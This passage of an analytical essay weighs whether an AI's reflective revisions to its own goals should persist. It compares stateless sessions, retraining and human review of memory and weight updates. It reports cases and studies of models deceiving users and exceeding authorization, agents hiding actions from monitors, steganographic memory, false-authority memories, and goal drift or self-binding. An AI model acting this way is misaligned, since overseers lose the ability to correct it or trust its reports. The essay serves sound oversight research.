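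Their results depend on the assumption that there is a best set of values for given conditions and that experience draws people toward it. They make no ethical claim for this assumption, and they acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. More importantly for the gap, the assistant in their model updates by following its user, without any reflection. The results therefore support building assistants that keep up with people, which a developer could do by recording each user's preferences or retraining regularly, but they don't cover an assistant that revises its goals through its own reasoning.

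Not every change in values is an improvement, either. According to the abstract of *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor hold back legitimate ones, but telling the two apart is hard even in a small experiment. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes people who took fewer considerations into account in later sessions. An AI should follow that change if they settled on well-formed views, but arguably not if they stopped weighing all the information in front of them.

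Qiu and colleagues tried to learn from history what progress looks like. They trained 18 models on texts from the 13th to the 21st century to stand in for the people of each century. In two of their three tests, a method scores better the closer it brings the AI, or the people it influences, to the values of later centuries. Scoring methods this way treats later values as better, which is easy to accept for slavery. But nobody can apply the measure to a moral change happening now, because the later centuries have not arrived.

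The argument would apply directly to the gap if an AI could make moral discoveries itself. *Against Coercion* (2026) uses "natural alignment" partly to describe an AI that develops good values even though its designers formulated their own values badly. This could happen, for example, if moral truths exist independently of human nature, as mathematical truths may, and an AI discovers them. *Against Coercion* gives AI a decent chance of doing so if such truths exist, but acknowledges that nobody knows how humans or AIs would discover them. An AI that made such a discovery in a stateless deployment would lose it when the session ended.

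People could still learn of the flaw. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes building AI systems that do moral philosophy, point out inconsistencies in existing views and produce original arguments. The hope is to improve human values before powerful AI spreads whatever values exist at the time. Such a system wouldn't need to rewrite its own goals, but people would need to read its arguments and take them seriously, which may be too much to expect when an argument condemns something they do every day.

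### What persistence offers safety

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* mainly lists risks, but it also describes ways lasting memory could make AI safer. The first is by helping to fix misgeneralization, where a model applies a lesson from training to a new situation that the lesson doesn't fit. If an agent can keep learning after release, its developers could retrain it on the new situation as soon as they see the failure. The post suggests that this could be more robust than the usual remedy of adding a line to the system prompt. It also says that methods that are good at teaching an agent new skills may not be good at correcting its goals.

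Memory could also improve what an AI reports about itself. Some researchers train models to confess to misbehaviour, but a model may have lost the information that explains what it did by the time it is asked to confess. At least at OpenAI, a reasoning model's earlier reasoning drops out of its context after each reply, and long contexts may lose other material as well. An honest AI with a detailed record of its past actions could give a better account of them. If the record is in plain language, human or automated monitors could use it to see what the agent knows over time, as well as what it is thinking at the moment.

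A commenter on the post adds that an agent's choice of what to remember may be better evidence of its values than its answers are, because the choice is harder to fake. The commenter also points out that persistence makes commitments and deals possible. For example, a developer might promise an AI something in return for admitting that its goals differ from the intended ones. An AI that remembers nothing cannot know whether the developer kept the last such promise.

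These are good reasons to give an AI a memory, but weaker reasons to let its conclusions about its own goals take effect. In the first case, the developers do the retraining. The other cases need a record of actions and promises, which a developer could in principle supply while deleting any entry in which the AI revises its aims. The separation would be imperfect, since a stored belief about who counts as a person can change what an old commitment requires. Still, most of these benefits are reasons against stateless deployment, and someone who wants to keep the gap could accept them.

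### When retraining is enough

Defenders of the gap reply that developers can correct a flawed goal by retraining the model. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly argues that the goals people give to AIs should change as people identify moral mistakes, but that allowing those goals to drift unintentionally would be a serious mistake.

Retraining works when developers learn of the flaw, agree that it is one and act. OpenAI did all three with the GPT‑4o update, and it could withdraw the flattering model without relying on the model's own reflection. A developer's correction also applies to every user, and so to all of the million conversations, but it takes days or months, while a shared memory might take minutes. An assistant's diagnosis of a flaw can help developers if someone reads it, and Anthropic, for example, invites Claude to disagree.

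Rousse would not count retraining as the system's own revision. On Rousse's view, the change has to come from a conflict between the system's standing commitments and the evidence, and periodic offline training doesn't work that way. For the man with the restaurant plan, it makes no difference who corrected the assistant. Rousse's distinction matters to people who want an AI that can answer for its conduct, which is a different aim from giving it good goals.

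The first condition can easily fail, because nobody reads a million conversations a day and users are poor at reporting a flaw they enjoy. Tomašev and colleagues include this effect in their model. They set the probability that someone uses the assistant at exp(−γ(1 − *s*)*d*²), where *d* is the distance between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them, γ is how sensitive users are to that distance, and *s* is the degree to which flattery hides it. As *s* approaches 1, people go on using the assistant almost regardless of how large *d* becomes, so the usage figures would look healthy to a developer. The assistant's own recognition of the problem might then be the earliest warning available, and it would be lost when the session ended unless somebody kept and read the transcript. But a way for the assistant to report the problem would be enough, without it having to change its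 own goals.

Developers might also hear the warning and reject it, but on contested moral questions their rejection settles little. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, which summarizes a 2025 paper by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, covers three ways of choosing an AI's values: asking the crowd, training on human ratings, and training on a written set of principles. Schuster and Kilov argue that none of these gives controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy where reasonable people disagree. The AI's private conclusion has no better claim to either. Developers could also accept the criticism and do nothing, because flattery keeps customers. A model that corrected itself would get around their reluctance by overruling the people responsible for it.

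Retraining is worst at correcting errors that developers share, because the people who rate the new model's answers have the same blind spot as those who rated the old one's. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes a loop in which models learn from human opinion, influence it, and then absorb the influenced opinion when they are next trained. In that loop, retraining helps keep the error in place. More frequent retraining would help a model keep up with its users' values, but Qiu and colleagues point out that only following people's values still tends to reinforce the status quo.

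Closing the gap offers something here that retraining cannot, but this is also where outsiders are least able to check the result. An AI built by a slaveholding society might come to oppose slavery, while another AI might talk itself into contempt for human welfare. Each would have abandoned a value its makers were sure of, and each might argue fluently for doing so. Developers who want to allow the first change and prevent the second need some test other than agreement with their present values. Requiring a person's approval doesn't supply that test, though a reviewer who has to read the argument may see a mistake that nobody had pointed out before.

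## The case for letting changes persist only after human review

Under the compromise, an AI may question its goals and propose changes, but people decide which changes last. The restaurant assistant could put the line "Approval is the wrong target; point out weaknesses in plans" into a queue that no later session reads. A reviewer would see the line and the conversation behind it, then approve it, reject it or limit it to one user. An attacker who persuaded the assistant would still need the reviewer's approval, and a sound diagnosis would no longer be lost when the session ended.

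Few existing designs require human review before a change can persist. Some rely on an automatic check instead of a person, and others let people inspect a change only after it has taken effect. Their designers were mostly concerned with false facts, security breaches or faulty training, so the designs need to be adapted before they can be used for an AI's judgements about its own goals.

### Reviewing what an AI remembers

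Text memory is the easiest place to require human review, because a person can read an entry before it takes effect. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) proposes four rules for an agent's memory of past events: people should be able to interpret the memories, users should be able to add or delete them, the memories should be stored so that users can detach them from the rest of the system, and the agent should not be able to edit them. An agent that reports its own performance from memories it can edit might earn a higher reward by altering them than by working better.

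Under these rules, the assistant's conclusion would enter memory as a record that on Tuesday it argued approval was the wrong target. The assistant could not rewrite that record as a standing instruction. But DeChant gives control to the user, who may be the wrong person to have it. The man with the restaurant plan might delete the entry because he preferred the praise. An entry that many people's assistants load needs a reviewer who answers to all of those people.

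DeChant also expects that raw records will often be too large to keep, so agents will store compressed versions, and people will read summaries or ask questions about them. The reviewer then depends on whatever system writes the summaries.

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, put the check before the write. Their framework, Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM), is a design on paper that they have not tested. Let *M* be the current memory, *M*core a set of protected facts and Δ*M* the entry that the agent wants to add:

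new memory = *M* ∪ Δ*M* if Δ*M* does not contradict *M*core

new memory = *M* otherwise

A program makes this decision without a person, by testing whether one statement contradicts another. When the agent later searches its memory, a second filter removes entries that the current user has no right to see, that lack proof of a trusted source or that have gone stale. Lam and colleagues measure staleness with a borrowed formula, w = exp(−(*t*/η)^κ), where *t* is the time since the agent last used the entry and η and κ set how fast entries fade. If η is 30 days and κ is 1, an entry unused for 30 days has a w of 0.37. The system also keeps a log of raw observations that it can add to but never alter. It periodically compares the working memory with this log and corrects any distortions or rolls the memory back.

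For goals, the check's effect depends on what the developer puts in *M*core. If the trained goal is not there, the check has nothing to compare the entry with. If it is there, the check rejects every entry that contradicts it, including a needed correction such as "Approval is the wrong target." Lam and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem, in which a strict filter rejects a user's new address because it conflicts with the old one. A contradiction check would be more useful if it sent the conflict to a person instead of rejecting the entry. Under the fading formula, an approved correction could also lapse merely because nobody asked about a business plan for a few months.

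In the Redwood Research post on the spread of bad values, Mallen proposes countermeasures that don't require anyone to approve each memory entry. Developers can keep separate memory banks, so that a value spreading through one does not reach the others. They can run some instances without memory, and they can periodically erase the memory or return to an earlier checkpoint. They can also look for entries that instances refer to unusually often or that change an instance's behaviour in worrying ways. Repeating the release audits during deployment would also help, but it takes a lot of staff time, and the auditors may already be busy with the next model.

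Mallen also proposes having a memoryless copy of the model monitor the copy that has memory. The monitor has never read any stored notes, so they can't have influenced it. But without memory, it may miss a bad action that only makes sense in light of earlier sessions. It also costs more to run, because it can't reuse the computation the other copy has already done.

A memoryless copy is also limited when the original goal is the problem, because it shares the agent's weights and therefore its trained flaws. If training made both seek approval, the copy would not flag flattery, and if the agent later became frank, the copy might report the frankness as a fault. The copy can show that memory has changed the agent, but someone else has to judge whether the change was an improvement.

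Mallen thinks that enlisting the AI's own help, auditing continually and adding a memoryless monitor could remove much of the risk with little loss of capability, if developers do them well. Periodic erasure fits less well with the compromise, because it destroys good corrections along with bad ones. A developer could avoid this by keeping two stores. Everything the assistant writes would go into a temporary store that expires after, say, a month, and a reviewer could copy entries into a permanent one. Most entries would then need no decision, and the permanent store would stay small enough for people to read in full.

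### Reviewing new weights

A reviewer cannot read a weight update in this way and has to rely on the data behind it, tests of the result and limits on its size. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), full retraining can shift behaviour on any task because every weight can change, so engineers need to rerun all the tests against a frozen baseline before release and keep the old checkpoint for rollback. In large production systems that learn continually, companies almost always confine the changes to part of the model, for example by using adapters, which are small sets of added weights. That makes a change easier to undo, since an engineer can remove the adapter and still have the original model.

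*In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats the loss of valid test results and outside sign-offs as the main problem with learning after release. It proposes restricting updates to a fixed set of possible weights that training provably cannot leave, while keeping the released file unchanged. This defines "bounded" precisely, but limiting the weights limits behaviour only if behaviour varies little within the permitted set. Bakman and colleagues' deliberately fragile models lost most of their refusals after a single training step, so a reviewer would also want tests of models from different parts of the set.

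Developers can also require approval for individual updates. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests withholding each weight update until the model produces an output that a monitor approves. If the monitor rejects an output, the model tries again and learns nothing from the rejected attempt. According to the post, there is no strong reason to expect a large loss of capability from this. The monitor would normally be another AI, with people setting its rules.

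The post also imagines giving a model a small amount of character training every day before redeployment, on a schedule like the one Jackson and colleagues describe. This training shapes a model's personality and values, and it might offset bad habits the model picks up during deployment. But it always pulls the model toward the character its developers chose. If the assistant had rightly given up flattery and the training examples rewarded warmth, the daily training could remove the correction before anyone had considered it. A developer who adopts this method needs a separate way to find out what the model had concluded.

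*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expects a developer to keep an agent that learns through unlimited weight changes mostly in-house and release snapshots of it as often as it can test them thoroughly. Each snapshot would replace the last, and customers would never use an untested version. But the untested version would still be working inside the company, perhaps on the next model, where a bad goal could do the most harm.

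OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that tests before deployment had missed and that appeared only when staff had limited access to a model trained for long tasks. Nothing suggests that the model had revised its goals. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests, improved the model's training, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. It then restored limited access. People caught the problem because they were watching a small deployment that they could stop.

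### Holding back a training run

OpenAI has since moved some of its gates earlier, into training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, while it trained smaller models and looked for more evidence of alignment.

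In September, OpenAI proposed making such decisions more systematic through safety cases, a practice from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a training run, the developer would make this argument before the finished model exists, so it has to cover what the model might do during training.

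The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the proposal asks for:

- AI agents and people check the training data, so that training does not reward cheating.
- Developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which a run must stop.
- The developer stores transcripts of the agents' activity so that nobody can alter them.
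- An urgent alert pauses the run automatically and calls a member of staff.

The proposal also says that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because training might then teach the model to write reasoning that graders score highly. This matters for any gate that depends on reading an AI's reflection. If graders penalized the restaurant assistant whenever it questioned its goal, it might stop writing down its doubts but still act on them, leaving reviewers no record of those doubts.

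OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure the plan would be enough but thought fully implementing it would put the field "miles ahead" of where it stood. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before outside release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

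OpenAI has refused at least one model recently. In September it cancelled the release of GPT‑6.1 Astra. According to thezvi's account of a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor did, and more often went beyond what they had authorised. OpenAI hoped to run further training from the same base model, so it could discard the faulty training without starting again. The compromise needs this kind of undoing for weights.

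These gates dealt with changes that people had made through training. No model had proposed the changes, though a developer could send a model's proposal through the same stages. A more serious worry is that the people reviewing changes may not see everything. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a pilot review by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but Redwood Research and METR had not verified the fixes.

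### Hearing an AI's disagreement

Anthropic invites Claude to disagree with it, including about Claude's goals. In its constitution for Claude, the company also hopes that Claude will reach a reflective equilibrium, where it endorses its core values as its own after careful reflection. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* infers that Anthropic expects a model's values to be more robust, and to carry over better to new situations, once the model has reflected on them a good deal.

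Under the compromise, Claude can propose amendments to the document, but Anthropic writes it and chooses what to train the next model on. An amendment reaches later models through training, and undoing it would take another amendment and more training. Anthropic acted on the requests that Claude Sonnet 3.6 made in its retirement interview, but these did not change later models' goals.

Claude's agreement with its values is weak evidence that they are good, because Anthropic trained Claude on them. A model trained to seek approval might sincerely endorse seeking approval. Disagreement is more informative, because it persisted despite training that pushed the other way. But a determined user can talk a model into disagreeing with nearly anything, so a single striking transcript may be better evidence about the user than about the constitution.

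A developer such as Anthropic could deal with this by putting the same question to thousands of separate sessions, worded in different ways and without hinting at an answer. An objection that recurs in a third of them deserves more of a reviewer's time than one that appears once. The method works best when the sessions share no memory, because one persuasive note in a shared memory could lead a thousand sessions to raise objections that only looked independent. Someone who favours human review therefore has a reason to keep some of the separation between sessions, so that reviewers can see what the trained model concludes without help from earlier ones.

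### Too much to read

Inviting an AI to disagree is easy, but someone has to read its replies. Suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, and its assistant writes one memory entry a week that bears on its goals for every 1,000 of them. Reading those 1.2 million entries at two minutes each would take 40,000 hours, a week's work for 1,000 full-time reviewers. Two minutes is enough to read an entry such as "Approval is the wrong target", but hardly enough to read the conversation behind it and decide whether the assistant was right. At 20 minutes each, the service would need 10,000 reviewers.

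A large company could pay for 1,000 reviewers, though it probably wouldn't need that many. Many sessions will reach the same conclusion in different words, so software can group the entries and let a person decide once for the whole group. The company can also review changes more strictly when they affect more users. A note that affects one user could take effect after automatic checks, with a button for deleting it, while a person would have to approve anything that affects other users. Changes to the shared weights would need the slowest review. A mistaken private note could still harm the person whose assistant loads it, but it would not spread to other users.

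Sampling reduces the work further. If reviewers read a random fraction *s* of all entries, and a harmful pattern appears in *n* entries, the chance that they see it at least once is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. Reading 1% would take ten people instead of 1,000. A pattern that appears in 300 entries would then have a 95% chance of being sampled, but one that appears only once would have a 1% chance. Sampling therefore works for detecting patterns that spread. It can't serve as an approval step, though, because somebody must still decide what happens to the other 99% of entries. Either they expire and the assistant loses nearly everything it proposed, or they take effect and the company relies on rollback.

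AI systems could read everything and pass on only what looks important to human reviewers. OpenAI's expanded monitoring works this way, according to Help Net Security. Small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and send possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. Likely breaches of critical security boundaries go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

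Those classifiers screen for data theft, unauthorised access and similar acts, which are easier to define than a change of goal. In Herd's example, an agent decides that "people" includes some animals, and that conclusion looks like an ordinary statement of fact. False alarms are also a problem. If each user's assistant saves ten entries a week, the service produces 12 billion a week. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless entry in 1,000 would send reviewers about 12 million, ten times the number they were hired to read. Reviewing only the goal-level changes is sensible, but it saves work only if a filter can recognise them.

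### Notes that claim more authority than they have

A reviewer also needs to know where an entry came from. The note "The user wants blunt criticism" should guide the assistant if the user said so, but it should carry much less weight if the assistant inferred it or found it on a web page. Memory systems routinely shorten conversations into notes like this one and can lose the source.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often that happens. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but the user stated it in only one. In the other, it came from a source with no right to authorise the action that would follow, such as an outside report. Seven models then turned the histories into memories, each using seven sets of instructions based mostly on widely used memory systems, for a total of 49 combinations.

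In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some memories implied more authority than the source had. The remaining combination avoided the error by saving none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the systems gave 17.8% of these claims false authority, kept 8.2% with their status intact and dropped 74.0%. GPT‑5.5 had the lowest average rate of false authority, 5.2%, largely because it saved few of the claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, 30.4%.

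Zhan and colleagues next gave agents the memories directly, along with a task that depended on the claim. The table shows how often the agents took the action when nobody had authorised it and when the user had, averaged over the seven models.

| What the agent received | Acted without authority | Acted with authority |
|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
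| The bare claim and a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The bare claim and a label stating its authority | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source in words and a label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With the bare claim, the agents acted about equally often whether or not they had permission, so they could no longer tell from the memory which was the case. The warning made them act less often in both cases but didn't help them tell the two apart. A human reviewer in the same position could be stricter or more lenient, but not more accurate. A separate label worked far better than a description in the text.

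The labels in the table were correct by construction, but a deployed system would have to work them out. Zhan and colleagues tested the whole process by having a model trace each memory to the message that supported it, then labelling the memory according to who wrote that message. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while successful authorised tasks rose from 139 to 140. The success rate was low because the system often failed to save the claim, which labelling cannot fix.

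In one kind of error in this benchmark, the memory records an assistant's suggestion as the user's decision, although the user never accepted it. The restaurant assistant might propose to be blunter, get no answer, and later find a note that the user had chosen bluntness. A review system that automatically approves people's instructions would then let the assistant's own idea through. Zhan and colleagues tested facts, preferences, rules and decisions, but not revisions of an AI's goals. Still, a label that marks an entry as the assistant's own proposal would be easy to add to any review system.

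*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) found a related failure in its benchmark. False authority arose when a memory restated something that had no authority, or when a legitimate update failed to register. Failed updates matter for undoing changes, because a memory may still record an approval that a reviewer has withdrawn. Restoring the exact record of what people had authorised nearly eliminated the unauthorised actions. Rebuilding the memory from the full history also improved safety and usefulness, but took more computing. Both remedies require the system to keep the original history, as Lam and colleagues' unalterable log would.

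### Slow drift and hidden content

Even a reviewer who sees each entry with its true source may approve a series of small steps that nobody would have approved as a single change. In an example from Lam and colleagues, a user likes mildly spicy dishes, a later summary says "likes spicy food", the next says "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends up recommending ghost pepper wings. A goal could change in the same way, with each version a plausible lesson from the one before. "Point out weaknesses in plans" might become "point out weaknesses even when the user asks for encouragement", and then "treat requests for encouragement as a sign of a weak plan".

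Lam and colleagues' periodic comparison of the memory with the log limits this kind of drift. If each rewriting adds an error of at most ε, the total error after *T* rewritings can reach *T*ε. If the system reconciles the memory with the log every *N* steps, the error stays near *N*ε, plus whatever the reconciliation leaves behind. After 10,000 steps, reconciling every 100 makes the bound about a hundredth of what it would be without reconciliation. This holds only if reconciliation works, which is a reasonable assumption for food because the log contains the user's own words.

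The log is less help with changes to goals. Reviewers could use it to confirm that the assistant's memory accurately records its conclusions and reasons, but to judge how its goals have changed, they would need to compare the assistant with the version that testers approved. They could ask the assistant the same few hundred questions with and without its notes, and judge the whole difference at once. They could also limit the total difference, so that a long series of small approved changes would eventually trigger a full review. Such a limit would also stop a large, justified correction, but the developer could make that correction by retraining.

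A reviewer may not be able to tell what a note does, even if it is in plain text. Mallen warns that AIs may find it easy to pass on bad goals through steganography (hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content). A developer could have a different model reword every note before saving it. That would break a code that depends on exact wording, but not one that depends on meaning, and each rewording could also lose the source of a claim. Mallen also thinks readable memory may be uncompetitive. If unreadable memory makes agents much more capable, a company that insists on text will lose some business to one that doesn't.

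### Reviewers who get it wrong together

Review adds little if the reviewers make the same mistake as the AI, or if their employer profits from that mistake. More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. Two independent reviewers who each miss one harmful change in ten will both miss one in a hundred, but two copies of the same model may miss the same one in ten.

A developer can bring in people with different interests, publish the proposals it rejects and let outsiders argue about them. The review by METR and Redwood shows that outsiders can find technical weaknesses in a developer's safeguards. It is less certain that they can find flaws in values, because they live in the same period as the developer and may share the same blind spots. AI could help through debate, one of the oversight methods Mallen mentions, in which one instance would defend a proposed change and another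 would attack it before a human judge. The judge would be in a better position than a reviewer who hears only from the AI proposing the change.

Reviewers may also approve entries by habit. At two minutes an entry, a full-time reviewer reads 1,200 a week. If one entry in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time and let through about one harmful entry a week. Approval rates would not distinguish this reviewer from a careful one. Managers could test reviewers by adding known harmful entries to the queue and counting how many each reviewer catches. But this only tests whether reviewers notice faults that managers can already recognise, and a subtle mistake in an argument about values is hard to plant.

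The default when reviewers don't decide also matters. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff are to stop an activity if they remain unsure, so a tired reviewer who does nothing useful at least does no harm. The equivalent for memory is that an entry expires unless someone approves it. When reviewers fall behind, this default protects against bad changes as strongly as keeping the gap does, but flawed goals also last just as long. The note about approval would wait behind a million others, and the assistant would keep praising restaurant plans until someone reviewed the note.

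## Whether reflection would improve or worsen an AI's goals

If an AI's reflection could durably change its goals, it would sometimes repair a bad goal and sometimes spoil a good one. A toy model, meant as an illustration and not a published result, shows how far above 50% the chance of repair must be for such changes to help overall.

Let *f* be the chance that training gave the AI a flawed goal. In each session, a worse goal durably replaces a sound one with probability *p*, and a sound goal durably replaces a flawed one with probability *c*. (In the earlier comparison of *pB* with *qH*, *p* stood for the chance of a sound correction. Here it stands for the chance of a corruption.) If *x*ₙ is the chance that the goal is flawed after *n* sessions, then

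*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ(1 − *c*) + (1 − *x*ₙ)*p*

In a stateless deployment *p* and *c* are both zero, so the chance stays at *f*. Once conclusions persist, it moves toward *p*/(*p* + *c*), wherever it started. Persistence therefore leaves the AI better off in the long run only if

*c*/*p* > (1 − *f*)/*f*

If one in ten of an AI's trained goals is flawed, there are nine sound goals for every flawed one, so reflection would improve the goals on balance only if it were more than nine times as likely to correct a flawed goal as to corrupt a sound one. If half are flawed, correction only has to be more likely than corruption.

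If reviewers must approve each change, and they pass a share *a* of the bad changes and *b* of the good ones, the long-run chance of a flawed goal becomes *pa*/(*pa* + *cb*). The table uses assumed values of 0.1 for *f*, 0.05 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*.

| Corrections compared with corruptions | Nothing persists | Everything persists | Changes persist after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 10% | 67% | 17% |
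| Equally likely | 10% | 50% | 9% |
| Nine times as likely | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Twenty times as likely | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |

With equal odds, these fairly discerning reviewers do only slightly better than freezing the AI. Strictness alone wouldn't help, because reviewers who passed 5% of good and bad changes alike would reach the same 50% as no review, but take twenty times as long.

The long run arrives sooner when more sessions feed the same memory. If *p* and *c* are both one in a million, the chance of a flawed goal moves halfway to its final value in about 350,000 sessions. That would take about eight hours for a memory shared by a million sessions a day, and more than 600 years for one person's private memory at ten sessions a week.

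The model counts every flawed goal as equally bad, though a weakness for flattery is far less harmful than contempt for human life. It treats sessions as independent, but an entrenched mistake would make later corrections less likely. It omits attackers who learn which arguments work and so raise *p*. It also ignores irreversible harm. If the chance of corruption is one in a million per session, a sound goal has only a 37% chance of lasting a million sessions uncorrupted. If a corrupted AI can do irreversible harm, the first corruption may matter more than the long-run average.

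Neither *p* nor *c* is known. There are arguments about whether capable AIs will question their goals and where that would lead, and experiments on how easily current models change their minds.

### Why an agent might question its goals

Seth Herd's agent, which sorts product reviews and then asks why it follows users' requests, has a practical reason to ask. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Herd points out that developers train agents to check what a subtask is for, because an agent that misunderstands a subtask wastes its work. There is no sharp line between that check and asking what the whole job is for. An agent that asks about its deepest goals will find them ambiguous, since they exist only as tendencies in its weights, so it has every reason to find out what they are. Herd grants that an agent has no reason to question a goal just to replace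 it, because an agent that gives up on fetching the coffee won't fetch the coffee.

Herd doesn't think anyone can predict whether reflection would improve or worsen an AI's goals. The agent might decide that its goal is to follow instructions, or to be helpful and harmless in the way its creators meant. It might also decide that it can supply its own goals without people, or that harmlessness outranks everything else and requires forcing people to be safe. Much of the danger comes from hypotheticals, because an agent that asks how its values would apply if it ran the world is applying them far outside its training, where they may give results nobody intended.

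Herd also gives reasons for hope, but doubts most of them. One is that a model that behaves well will choose good goals, much as a kind ten-year-old usually becomes a kind adult. Herd replies that people have brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward that keep working while they reason, and that language models lack these. Another is that training on long tasks penalises an agent for switching goals halfway. But once the agent stops switching during training, the penalty no longer makes its goals more stable, so they may still change in situations that training didn't cover. Developers could also train models not to reason about their top-level goals. Herd expects this to fail eventually, because the agent would have to reason brilliantly about every system except itself.

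An agent might also conclude that it has no deep goals and keep taking requests. Herd finds this plausible but unstable, since someone will eventually ask it to pursue a goal as well as it can, and making that goal permanent would help it do so. He is more favorable toward monitoring, including having a fresh copy of the model review goal and memory updates before they take effect. He expects companies to skimp on monitoring and a capable agent to learn to hide its reasoning. Still, he thinks some of these measures might work long enough that a capable AI could help align its successors.

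One objection to Herd's argument is that understanding a goal needn't weaken it. A person can know exactly why people get thirsty and still be thirsty. Developers have used enormous amounts of computation to make models follow instructions, and a model may be no more able to reason away that tendency than a person is to reason away thirst. On the other hand, hunger strikers still feel hungry but refuse food because they have adopted a goal that they rank higher. An assistant could likewise keep its tendency to follow instructions but act on a conclusion that overrides it.

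This evidence makes it likely that both *p* and *c* are above zero in capable agents with memory, but it gives very little indication of which is larger.

### What happens to values that conflict

Suppose the restaurant assistant is frank about code but flatters people about their business plans, because programmers rewarded frankness and entrepreneurs rewarded praise. If it notices the inconsistency, it could replace this mixture with either of two simpler principles. It could conclude that honesty is the real principle and its flattery was a lapse, or that the real principle is to give people what they reward and its frankness about code was one instance of that.

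Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, which means preserving existing values and goals. Utilitarians put simplicity first. In Ngo's examples, an AI that values both human morality and coordination with other AIs might come to value benevolence toward all agents, while one that values emotional connection with people, or appearing trustworthy, might come to value gaining influence over them. He thinks such shifts are hard to predict or detect.

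This trade-off may keep reflection from repairing the restaurant assistant. Seeking approval explains both its frankness and its flattery, so adopting approval as its principle would preserve all of its old behaviour, while adopting honesty would mean giving up the flattery. When a flawed goal produced the behaviour, that goal may often be the simplest explanation for it. An assistant reasoning only from its own habits could then become more committed to the flaw. To reach honesty, it needs something else to reason from, such as a belief about what its developers intended.

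Ngo expects early AGIs to be more conservative than people, because large networks have less need to compress what they know. He also describes an opposite process, in which values become narrower and more specific, and thinks it might keep pulling a model back toward what training rewarded. He acknowledges that the whole account is speculative.

A commenter on the post asked why an agent would systematize its values at all. An agent that cares about Alice and Bob might aim at a healthy economy, but only as a means of helping them. The commenter argued that finding a principle that covers all its values gives the agent no reason to care about the principle instead. Ngo answered that the original values are often too vague to keep as they are. For example, someone with two conflicting moral rules has no procedure for choosing between them, and working one out changes what the rules mean. If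 Ngo is right, reflection will change vague or conflicting values the most, and developers could reduce its effects by settling the conflicts first.

Some goals would survive reflection unchanged. Lucassen and colleagues' *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) calls an AI's alignment reflectively stable if the AI would stay aligned to the same goals when given the choice to modify itself. If a sound goal is stable in this sense, *p* is near zero even when the AI has memory. But a flawed goal can also be stable, in which case *c* is near zero.

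Herd suggests that reasoning could make an agent's goals stable. An agent with several open-ended goals realises that they compete and that a later change of mind could defeat any of them, so it has a reason to rank them and bind its future self to the ranking. In a long, heavily prompted session that Herd ran with Claude Opus 4.1 about its goals, the model came up with the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting them. Herd had once hoped that this tendency would lock in whatever good goals an AI started with. He now expects an agent to ask first which of its goals matter most, and that inspection might go wrong. Once the agent bound itself, *p* and *c* in the toy model would both drop to zero, and the agent would keep whatever goal it then held.

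### Whether narrow habits survive reflection

Many restraints that developers want are habits tied to a context, such as doing research without breaking into other people's computers. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue, starts from the claim that context-dependent goals are unstable under reflection. One participant defends the claim and the other, Matt, doubts it. Their main example is an AI that runs short of computing power during a six-month research project and could get more by hacking a server.

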